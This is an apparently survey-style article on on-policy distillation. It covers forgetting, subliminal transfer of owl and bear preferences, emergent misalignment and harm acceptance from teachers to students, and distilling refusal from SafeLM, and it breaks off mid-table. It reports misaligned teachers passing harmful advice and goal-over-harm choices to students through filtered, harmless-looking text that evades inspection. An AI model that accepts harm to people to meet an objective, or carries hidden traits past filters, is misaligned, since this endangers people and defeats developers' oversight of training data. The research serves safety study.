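Thinking Machines found that training a model on its own text can make it worse at following instructions. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then trained the same model on those answers with SFT. The answers contained nothing new for the model to learn, but its score on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions described in the previous section, fell at every practical learning rate.

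Thinking Machines attributes this to the finite number of samples in each batch. If a token has a probability of 0.4, SFT pushes its logit up by 0.6 when the sample contains that token and down by 0.4 when it does not. These pushes cancel on average, because 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4, but in any one batch they usually don't, so the weights move. The samples are then off-policy, because the model no longer matches the one that wrote them.

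On-policy distillation from a fixed copy of the student avoids this. At the start, the teacher and student give every token the same probability, so every sampled-token score is zero and training doesn't change the student's weights. If the student later drifts, training on the scores pulls it back toward the copy.

The fixed teacher matters at least as much here as the fresh text. If a developer kept the saved samples but used the original model's full probabilities as the target at each prefix, the forward KL gradient, q − p, would also be zero at the start. The damage in the experiment may therefore have come from using single sampled tokens as targets rather than from using saved text.

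### Recovering instruction following

Thinking Machines used the same idea to repair a model. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and followed instructions well. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents taught it many of the facts but made it worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written before this training reduced the decline, but no proportion of them prevented it.

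The company then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This phase contained no company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

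Distillation restored four of the six IFEval points that the student had lost in the mixed training. Document recall also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the student saw no documents in this phase. It may have become better at answering questions with facts it had already learned, but Thinking Machines gives only one result for each model, so part of the difference may be chance.

The experiment lacks a control in which the damaged student trains on the original Qwen3-8B's responses to the same chat prompts. The 30% of chat data in the earlier phase is not a substitute, because the student was learning the documents at the same time. The company's test of SFT on a model's own samples is not a substitute either, because it used an undamaged model, which SFT could only make worse, while a damaged student has lost abilities to regain. Without the control, the recovery could come from the student's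 own text, from the original model as the target, or simply from returning to chat prompts after the documents.

### On-policy training that forgets more

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training a student on its own text does not guarantee that it retains what it learned earlier. They compared reinforcement learning with self-distillation, two methods in which the student writes the training text. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a correct solution or feedback. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn.

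Self-distillation learned faster at first. It raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for reinforcement learning. After all four tasks, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had fallen from an initial 48.9% to 9.9%. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished above the original model in every category.

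This comparison is seriously flawed because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times higher than reinforcement learning did (1 × 10⁻⁵ against 1 × 10⁻⁶) and four times as many questions per step. Given what Piskorz and colleagues found, the higher learning rate could account for much of the forgetting.

The self-distillation version described above used a fixed teacher. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed during the third task and its scores stayed near zero. Both versions used the same learning rate and text written by the student, so an unstable teacher can ruin training even when the student writes the text.

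Wang and colleagues also explain why a teacher can cause more forgetting than a reward. Let z be the original model's chance of success. Among all models with a given higher success rate, the closest to the original keeps its proportions among the correct responses and, separately, among the incorrect ones. Any other model with the same success rate has an extra KL divergence of

$$z\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})_{\text{correct}} + (1-z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})_{\text{incorrect}}$$

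where each divergence compares the two models' proportions within that group of responses. In the earlier example, z is 0.4, the divergence among correct responses is 1.19, and there is only one kind of incorrect response. The extra divergence is 0.4 × 1.19, or 0.48, which is the difference between the two trained models in the table.

Wang and colleagues apply this result to self-distillation, but the calculation holds for any teacher. A student rewarded for correct answers can keep its own methods, while one trained on a teacher's probabilities learns to use the teacher's methods as often as the teacher does. It can therefore end up far from where it began, even though it trains on its own text.

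### Where the findings conflict

Much of the dispute arises because the experiments compare different things:

| Experiment | Text in the two conditions | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Piskorz and colleagues | Student, teacher | Nothing, within each matched pair |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Student, fixed demonstrations | Reward or demonstrations as the source of feedback |
| Chen and colleagues | Student, a larger model | Reward or demonstrations as the source of feedback |
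| Wang and colleagues | Student, student | Reward or teacher, learning rate, batch size |

Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT even if student-written text makes little difference in distillation. With a reward, the student's own text includes the correct answers it already tends to give, and training can converge on those. In distillation, training on either student or teacher text moves the student towards the same teacher. The advantage that Shenfeld and colleagues describe should therefore shrink when a teacher defines the target, as Piskorz and colleagues observed.

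Studies disagree on whether a low learning rate solves the problem of forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried one-tenth of their usual rate for SFT and found less forgetting but also less learning, even with more passes through the data. Piskorz and colleagues found that the same low rate did not reduce accuracy with forward KL. However, Chen and colleagues' usual rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ was twice the high rate in the distillation experiments. Their test also trained the student on correct answers it had written itself. Because the student could already produce those answers, it may need larger updates to gain as much as it would from a stronger teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, because SFT caused more forgetting across dozens of settings.

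The link between KL divergence and forgetting could still hold in distillation if a higher learning rate moves the student further from its original predictions on the new task. Measuring that distance for students that reach equal accuracy with different learning rates and training text would test both accounts.

Preserving a student's old behaviour can also conflict with learning the teacher's dispositions. A student that stays close to its original model keeps its old faults along with its old refusals. In another experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, described in the next section, students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept reasoning in English despite having a Spanish-speaking teacher.

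## Transfer of misalignment, preferences and style

A student can acquire its teacher's traits from text that shows no sign of them. Researchers call this subliminal learning, or subliminal transfer. Because of it, inspecting the training text and removing anything harmful offers less protection than it seems to. Researchers first observed the effect in students trained on teacher-written text, which left open whether it also happens in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

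### Owls and number sequences

Cloud and colleagues described the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025):

1. They gave a language model a preference for owls.
2. This model, the teacher, wrote sequences of numbers.
3. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the preference.
4. A student that had started as the same model, but without the preference, went through SFT on the numbers.
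5. The student came to prefer owls too.

Numbers, computer code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned in the same way. But Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models that started from different random weights.

Their theoretical explanation also relies on a shared start. In a simplified version, fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d from the weights it shared with the student. At any prefix, the teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how each logit responds to each weight. For models this close, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by about

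$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} F J d, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(q) - q q^{\top}$$

where q is the student's distribution over the next token and F converts small differences in logits into differences in probability. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$d^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,(Jd)^{\top}F\,(Jd) = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{q}(Jd) \ge 0$$

The last expression is the variance of the logit differences when tokens come from the student's distribution. A variance is never negative, so each small step moves the student partly in the direction fine-tuning moved the teacher, even if the text is about numbers. This movement may not include the change that produces a preference for owls, so the argument does not guarantee that a given trait will transfer.

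The formula doesn't depend on whether the teacher or the student wrote the prefix. If the argument holds, a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities should also pick up the teacher's traits when it trains on its own text.

### Three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* appears to be the first test of this prediction for misalignment. The researchers made each teacher by training an ordinary chat model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B or OLMo-3-7B) on 4,100 harmful responses of one kind. There were 12 kinds, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), so the researchers made 12 teachers from each model. The teachers also behaved badly on subjects and tasks outside their harmful training, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

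Each student started as the same chat model as its teacher, before the harmful training. It then trained on 240 harmless prompts from 29 subject areas, in one of three ways:

- **SFT** on the teacher's responses.
- **Off-policy distillation** on the same responses, with forward KL over the full vocabulary.
- **On-policy distillation** on the student's own responses, with the sampled-token score.

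The teacher wrote five responses to each prompt. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each response from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. The researchers kept only responses that scored at least 60 on both. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote as many responses to each prompt as the researchers had kept from the teacher. All three methods used batches of eight and three passes through the prompts. The researchers tried six learning rates for each method and reported the best run.

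Gemini also judged the finished students. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count. The calculation excluded refusals, so a student could not lower its rate by refusing more often. A larger Gemini model had written the harmful training responses, so models from one family wrote the data, filtered it and judged the results. The researchers checked the judge against human labels and a second model, but they caution that another judge could give different absolute rates.

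The table gives the share of misaligned responses, averaged over the 12 teachers and 12 matching sets of test prompts.

| Model | Teachers | SFT | On-policy distillation | Off-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT in every model family, by 10 to 12 percentage points, and about as much as off-policy distillation. For Llama, the gap between on-policy distillation and SFT grew from 2.9 points after one pass to 8.7 points after three, in pass-by-pass results that differ slightly from the averages above.

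### General prompts and mathematics problems

The lead also depended on the prompts. In another experiment with Llama, the researchers used four of the teachers, whose harmful training had covered advice or critique in medicine or sports. They tested the students on the same four kinds of prompt. The rates are higher here because the tests left out summarization, where students seldom gave misaligned responses. The original chat model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

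| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, SFT closed 66% of the gap between the original model and the teachers, and on-policy distillation closed 79%. On mathematics problems, SFT closed 25% of the gap and on-policy distillation closed 23%.

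The students trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with over six times as many responses and about twice as many updates as in the general-prompt runs, so too little training cannot explain the lower rates. The researchers suggest that mathematical solutions contain fewer places where a misaligned model would write a different token from an aligned one. For example, there is almost no choice about what to write after "3 × 5 =", but a reply about a sports injury involves a choice at every recommendation.

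Still, training on mathematics alone nearly quadrupled the share of misaligned responses to test prompts unrelated to mathematics. Thinking Machines had trained a student on a single problem, which raised the possibility that narrow prompts can transfer broad habits. The mathematics result shows that narrow prompts can transfer misalignment, though less strongly than varied prompts do.

### What the on-policy lead can and cannot show

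The on-policy students learned through reverse KL, while the other two methods use forward KL, so this comparison alone doesn't show that student-written text transmits misalignment better than teacher-written text.

The amount of feedback matters too. SFT and off-policy distillation use the same text and the same direction of divergence, but replacing single tokens with full probabilities raised Llama's average from 29.8% to 39.9%. On-policy distillation beats SFT by about as much, and it also provides more information than SFT because the score for each sampled token includes the teacher's probability for that token. Its lead may therefore come from the richer feedback, the reverse KL, training on the student's own text, or some combination.

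To separate the effect of the text from that of the divergence, the researchers had the original chat model write responses before training began, then trained the student on them with the full-vocabulary forward KL of off-policy distillation. Transfer was about as strong as with teacher-written text. For the teachers with harmful training in summarization, for example, Llama students reached 19.8% on student text and 18.6% on teacher text, and Qwen students reached 20.6% and 20.5%. Who wrote the text therefore mattered little under forward KL, and Piskorz and colleagues likewise found that it mattered little for accuracy. The researchers ran no matching test of reverse KL on teacher-written text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the source matters under the divergence that on-policy distillation normally uses.

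The main comparison had another imbalance, since the researchers filtered only the teacher's responses. An on-policy student could have written a few misaligned responses, and the teacher's high scores could have made such responses more common. To test this, the researchers had Gemini screen the student's responses before each update and discard any that scored 60 or less for alignment or coherence. This removed 15–20% of the responses.

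| Model | On-policy, filtered | On-policy, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Filtering made almost no difference, so the teacher's scores on acceptable responses can be enough to make a student misaligned. A developer who finds nothing wrong in the student's rollouts therefore cannot conclude that the teacher is safe.

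### The teacher sets the direction and the text the amount

Off-policy distillation lets one model write the text and another score it. The researchers used this to separate the two roles in Qwen3-14B. One teacher had become misaligned through medical tutoring, and the other through sports summarization. Each of them supplied the probabilities for text written by either, and the students then took four tests:

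| Scoring teacher's harmful training | Writer's harmful training | Medical tutoring | Sports summarization | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summarization | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summarization | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summarization | Sports summarization | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

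The student took on the scoring teacher's pattern of misalignment, regardless of who had written the text. Changing the scoring teacher moved the rate on medical tutoring by more than 50 percentage points, while changing the writer moved no rate by more than 5.

Misalignment can transfer even when the text being scored was not written by a misaligned model. In another test, misaligned Llama teachers scored the reference solutions that came with 2,000 mathematics problems. The students' average rate of misaligned responses rose from 6.7% before training to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teachers scored their own solutions. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears in the student, while the data control how much of it transfers.

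An aligned teacher can also undo misalignment. In one experiment, the original chat model was the teacher for students that had gone through harmful training. SFT, off-policy distillation and on-policy distillation on general prompts all reduced misalignment to near its level before the harmful training.

Off-policy distillation reduced misalignment even when the training text was harmful. Each student was trained to match the aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the responses that had made it misaligned. The average misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen. SFT on the same responses would have reinforced the harmful behaviour.

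Aligned teachers restored nearly all of the student's good behaviour, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that the models' original safety training makes alignment easier to restore. The comparison is also uneven, because each misaligned student had started as a copy of its aligned teacher and only had to undo a recent change. A different aligned teacher might do less well.

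### A teacher told to reason in Spanish

If the text only controls how much of a trait transfers, some combinations of text and divergence might transfer almost none of it. Piskorz and colleagues found one such combination. Their teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whose prompt contained a correct worked example and an instruction to speak only Spanish. The 1.5-billion-parameter student answered science questions without seeing that instruction. After training, GPT-5 labelled the language of the student's responses.

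| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher-written text** | Spanish passes on almost completely | Spanish passes on almost completely |
| **Student-written text** | Spanish passes on almost completely | Student mostly stays in English |

Neither student-written text nor reverse KL alone was enough to keep the student in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once the student has started in English, the teacher still assigns reasonable probability to English continuations despite its instruction. Reverse KL lets the student match these continuations without learning the Spanish alternatives.

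This is the opposite of the misalignment result, where student text with reverse KL transmitted the trait well. The reason may be that this combination changes how often a student says things it already says, but has little effect on things it almost never says. That explanation is an inference, not a finding of either paper.

The gradient formulas from the section on divergences give an idea of the difference in size. For a prefix with only two possible options, the table shows how strongly training raises the logit of the option the teacher prefers.

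| Option the teacher prefers | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin in Spanish | 0.95 | 0.000001 | +0.95 | +0.00002 |
| Begin in Spanish, after some SFT on Spanish | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.90 | +0.28 |
| Tell an injured runner to train through the pain | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.60 | +0.27 |

The probabilities are invented. A chat model asked a question in English almost never begins its answer in Spanish, so reverse KL hardly changes that choice. The same model may sometimes give careless advice, and reverse KL can make such advice more frequent. The second row suggests a test. If the explanation is right, a short round of SFT that makes the student begin in Spanish 5% of the time should allow on-policy distillation with reverse KL to raise that rate the rest of the way to the teacher's.

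The forward KL result on student text supports the explanation. The student picked up the teacher's preference for Spanish even though the student had written all the training text, so the teacher's probabilities on that text must have favoured Spanish at some point, most likely at the first word. Training with reverse KL did not transfer this preference, even though it was present in the teacher's probabilities.

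The result for reverse KL on teacher-written text is harder to explain. The student learned to respond in Spanish, even though the push towards Spanish at the first word is just as small, because the prefix there is only the prompt. Later in the response, the prefix is already in Spanish and the student predicts more Spanish. Reverse KL can strengthen those predictions, and the effect may spread to the opening because all positions share the same weights. Piskorz and colleagues similarly suggest that training on the teacher's text can bias the student towards the teacher's style.

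For misalignment, the explanation can hold only at the level of individual tokens. Filtering out misaligned responses did not reduce transfer, although it should have if on-policy distillation worked by making whole misaligned responses more common. A response that the judge accepts still contains many small choices, such as whether to add a warning or how confidently to recommend something. A misaligned teacher can shift these choices without pushing any single response past the judge's threshold.

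The two experiments also differ in how the teacher acquired its trait. Each misaligned teacher was fine-tuned from the same starting point as its student, whereas the Spanish-speaking teacher was a larger model following an instruction. The mathematical argument about shared weights therefore applies only to the misaligned teachers, which may explain some of the contrast.

### Animal preferences without a shared start

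Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student need to share a starting point. They mostly used Pythia, a family of small base models. The 160-million-parameter model has several versions that differ in their initial weights or in the order of the same pretraining data. The researchers measured a model's preference for an animal as the probability it assigns to the animal's name after prompts about favourite animals.

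They first repeated the number-sequence experiment with many training settings. The table shows how often a student had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase in the probability of the animal's name in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
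| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but it can happen when they don't. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

For on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues trained the teacher on synthetic documents that presented the bear as people's favorite animal. The student continued ordinary documents from their first 64 tokens. The researchers removed any text that mentioned bears or related words, then trained the student with full-vocabulary reverse KL. Control students learned from a teacher trained on synthetic documents that contained no animals.

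The preference also transferred in this setting, and pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage. Across larger models and other families, it transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In a related set of runs, reusing a few hundred distinct samples many times produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 samples did.

This result limits the explanation proposed for the Spanish experiment. The student's training text never mentioned bears, and "bear" must have been a very unlikely next word at most positions. Reverse KL should therefore have changed the word's probability only weakly, yet the student acquired the preference. A preference for something that never appears in the rollouts can thus pass from teacher to student. Many small changes may add up, or changes to other tokens may affect the preference through the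 shared weights.

To see which tokens transferred the preference, the researchers restricted the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, this time with forward KL. They then removed 43 tokens that spelled animal names. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. Almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Most of the preference seems to transfer through the probabilities of animal names, while a smaller part seems to transfer through other tokens and depend on a shared starting model, as the argument about weights would predict. However, some words related to bears may have stayed in the loss and contributed to this smaller part.

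A teacher's own answers imperfectly predicted how much of the preference its students would acquire. When the synthetic documents stated the preference for bears at the beginning instead of the end, the teacher preferred bears about as strongly, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Transfer also depended on the student. A Pythia model taken from early in pretraining, after 2,000 steps, could pass the preference to later versions but acquired almost none of it from them, although their preference was stronger. Similarly, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

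All these experiments used base models and measured narrow preferences, mostly for animals. A higher probability for one word is a much narrower change than a general tendency to give harmful advice.

### Accepting harm to reach a goal

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a broader disposition with students from other model families. They measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager chooses between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these cases in which the model avoids the harmful action.

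Two teachers were trained from Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm and the other to avoid it. Harm avoidance was 50.6% in the original model, 24.9% in the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% in the harm-avoiding one. The teachers' general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests did not change significantly.

For SFT, both teachers answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. For on-policy distillation, the students answered 6,943 knowledge questions, and a teacher scored each token of their answers. The table gives the students' harm avoidance after training.

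| Student | Training | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On-policy distillation | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | SFT | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | On-policy distillation | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 points |

The disposition passed on through both SFT and on-policy distillation, and the gap was statistically significant for both students. But while SFT reproduced 88% of the teachers' 31.4-point gap in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Granite, on-policy distillation reproduced only 24% and 29%. Behaviours deliberately planted in a teacher can thus also pass to a student through on-policy distillation.

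This reverses the order for misalignment on general prompts, where on-policy distillation transmitted more than SFT. The questions may partly explain the reversal, because factual and scientific answers leave less room for a disposition to appear, and on-policy distillation had also transmitted no more than SFT on mathematics problems. The students also came from different model families than the teacher and split text into tokens differently, so Tang and Yen had to estimate the scores with a special method. As in the misalignment experiments, SFT and on-policy distillation differed in the divergence used as well as in who wrote the text.

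Tang and Yen then looked for the tokens that carried the disposition in the SFT text. They marked the roughly 2% of tokens where the other teacher would have written something different. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these tokens from the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of other tokens did not reduce the gap much for Qwen2.5 and slightly widened it for Granite. Students still differed in the expected direction after another model had paraphrased every answer, so inspecting or rewording the text is not a reliable defence.

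Later safety training did not fully remove the difference either. Tang and Yen trained Qwen2.5 students on pairs of better and worse responses to safety-related prompts. Harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher, and from 45.6% to 52.1% in a student of the original Qwen3-32B. The gap shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

The transfer was also specific to how the teachers differed. They differed in how they weighed harm against a goal but not clearly in how often they refused harmful requests, and their students showed no consistent difference in refusal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that when a teacher's refusal is weak, SFT on harmless text can pass that weakness on to students from the teacher's own family.

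## Transfer of safety behaviour to a different model

If a teacher's weak refusal can pass to its students, strong refusal might too. One carefully trained model could then make others safer, including larger models from other families. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with on-policy distillation in *Can Native Safety Travel?*.

### A teacher with safety built into pretraining

Most developers teach a model to refuse after pretraining, by fine-tuning it on a fairly small set of examples. Further fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. To make the teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text instead. They scored web documents for risk and rewrote the moderately unsafe ones in a safer form. They turned the most unsafe ones into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, and into educational articles.

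SafeLM refuses reliably but is a weak model. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning it averages 27.4%, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining and the same later safety training. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, SafeLM scores 26.6%. A useful method would transfer SafeLM's refusals without its low ability.

### The loss and the test

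The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which shares SafeLM's tokenizer. For each prompt from SafeLM's safety data, the student wrote two responses of up to 256 tokens. The distillation loss was reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. Shang and colleagues combined it with a second loss to preserve the student's usefulness:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{utility}}$$

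The utility term is SFT on instruction-following data. Two of its three datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, contain safety examples, so the student could also learn to refuse from this data, not only from its teacher. The ordinary safety training in the comparison uses the same three datasets.

The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful requests, with a classifier judging the responses. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass through GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and measured its ASR again. The table gives the average ASR over the four sets of requests. Accuracy is the average on the four ability tests before the mathematics training.

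| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SafeLM, ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

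After the mathematics training, on-policy distillation from SafeLM had closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary safety training and SafeLM, with no loss of accuracy. The second row shows that this robustness depends on the teacher. The third shows that training on SafeLM's own responses did not produce it, at least with the loss used there.

### Equal scores can hide different dispositions

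Before the mathematics training, the two students of SafeLM looked equally safe. Their averages differed only because of HarmBench, one of the four sets, where they complied with 0.62% and 1.25% of requests. If the set has 320 requests, which fits these percentages, the difference is two responses. From these results alone, teacher-written text would seem to transfer refusal as well as student-written text does.

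An ASR near zero is weak evidence of how firmly a model refuses, especially in this test, where the model always writes its most probable token. Suppose one student begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.73, another does so with probability 0.993, and both otherwise comply. Both refuse every time in the test, because refusal is the more probable option. The logit for refusing is higher than the logit for complying by 1 in the first student and by 5 in the second. If later training raises the logit for complying by 2 relative to refusing, the first student complies every time in the test and the second still always refuses.

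A disposition is a stable tendency, so fine-tuning a student on unrelated data is a reasonable way to test for one. The test is indirect, though, because the same data may change one student's weights more than another's. Researchers could also sample responses at random or measure the probability of refusal directly, which would reveal when refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance, without further training.

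Shang and colleagues made one direct measurement. They had the original SmolLM2 continue harmful prompts and found the positions where it wrote harmful words. At those positions, on-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words almost as much as SafeLM did. Off-policy distillation lowered it much less, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. However, the five words shown were chosen because both SafeLM and its on-policy student strongly suppressed them, so the comparison favours the on-policy method.

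In one example, the student was asked for the best tools for scraping email addresses. After 250 training steps, it apologised but still offered information about popular tools. By step 500, it refused without recommending any.

### Student-written text or reverse KL

Shang and colleagues attribute the on-policy student's advantage to training on its own text, which lets the teacher correct harmful responses that the teacher would rarely write itself. This applies the argument about compounding errors to refusal. But the on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the choice of divergence could also explain the result.

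When a student complies far more often than its teacher, reverse KL pushes compliance down much harder than forward KL does, as with student B in the section on divergences. *SafeSteer* (2026), which also uses on-policy distillation to teach refusal, reports that reverse KL worked better than an alternative KL loss and attributes this to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. In the misalignment experiments of the previous section, training on student-written text and training on teacher-written text produced about equal transfer under forward KL.

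Training two more students, one on its own text with forward KL and one on SafeLM's text with reverse KL, would separate the effect of the text from that of the divergence. If the first student also ended near 5%, the text would be the likely cause. If the first ended near 15% and the second near 5%, the divergence would be the cause. If both ended near 15%, that would mean the student needs both its own text and reverse KL.

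The evidence is also narrow. Few developers have released models with safety pretraining, so every safety result comes from the same teacher. The tests measure compliance with harmful requests and correct answers, but not refusals of harmless requests. A student that had become more cautious about everything could therefore get the same scores.

### When two models split a word differently

To extend the method to other model families, Shang and colleagues used Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Llama's tokenizer differs from SafeLM's, which creates two problems. The same response can have a different number of tokens in each model, and the models' next-token distributions cover different vocabularies.

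Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, proposed a simple solution called Universal Logit Distillation (ULD). It pairs the two models' tokens by position and ignores whatever is left over at the end of the longer sequence. At each position it sorts both lists of probabilities from highest to lowest, adds zeros to the shorter list, and sums the differences:

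$$D_{\text{ULD}} = \sum_i \big|\,q_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\,\big|$$

Here q₍ᵢ₎ and p₍ᵢ₎ are the student's and teacher's i-th highest probabilities, regardless of which tokens they belong to. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.97 and complies with 0.03, while the student does the reverse, both sorted lists are 0.97 and 0.03, so the distance is zero even though the models behave in opposite ways. The original form of ULD also has a second loss that trains the student on the teacher's written answers, and the student learns from these which tokens to prefer.

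Pairing by position causes further errors. Take a refusal that ends "with ammonium nitrate." SafeLM writes "ammonium" as one token, while Llama writes "ammon" and "ium". If both models write "nitrate" as one token, the pairs are:

| SafeLM's token | Llama's token under ULD | Llama's tokens under GOLD |
|---|---|---|
| ammonium | ammon | ammon + ium |
| nitrate | ium | nitrate |
| . | nitrate | . |

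ULD drops Llama's full stop and compares the models at the wrong places from "ium" onwards. General On-Policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025), groups tokens that cover the same text. If Llama gives "ammon" a probability of 0.20 and then "ium" a probability of 0.90, the probability of the whole word is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. GOLD can then compare this group with SafeLM's single token.

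The grouping is exact only for the text the student wrote. GOLD multiplies all of the student's probabilities at "ammon" by 0.90, so an alternative such as "water" also loses a tenth of its probability, even though "ium" would rarely follow "water". GOLD can also locate the groups incorrectly. In its original code, a marker that Llama 3 puts at the start of its text could put the whole response in one group. Hugging Face fixed this in June 2026 by comparing byte positions.

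Once the groups line up, GOLD directly compares the probabilities of tokens with identical text in both vocabularies. Shang and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence for this comparison. For the remaining tokens, GOLD uses ULD's sorted comparison. These presumably include "ammonium", since Llama needs two tokens for it. Common words are more likely to be in both vocabularies, which should help with refusals, since refusals usually begin with words such as "I" and "sorry".

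The method works less well when the teacher's and student's vocabularies have little in common. Hugging Face distilled a Qwen teacher into three students on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A Qwen student with nearly the same vocabulary scored 65%, a Llama student with 64% overlap scored 42%, and a Gemma student with 6% overlap scored 3%. The students also differed in other ways, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference in scores.

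Newer methods are designed to use more of the teacher's information. *SimCT* (2026) compares the models on short continuations that both can write, even if one needs more tokens, so it can directly compare one model's "ammonium" with the other's "ammon" plus "ium". It did better in mathematics and programming than methods that use only shared tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) also matches chunks of text, in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a stricter option, which computes reverse KL only where the tokens align exactly and only over the shared vocabulary. This option leaves out special tokens, such as the markers that end a response.

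### Results in the Llama students

With GOLD, SafeLM made both Llama students more robust than ordinary safety training did:

| Student | Training | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy |
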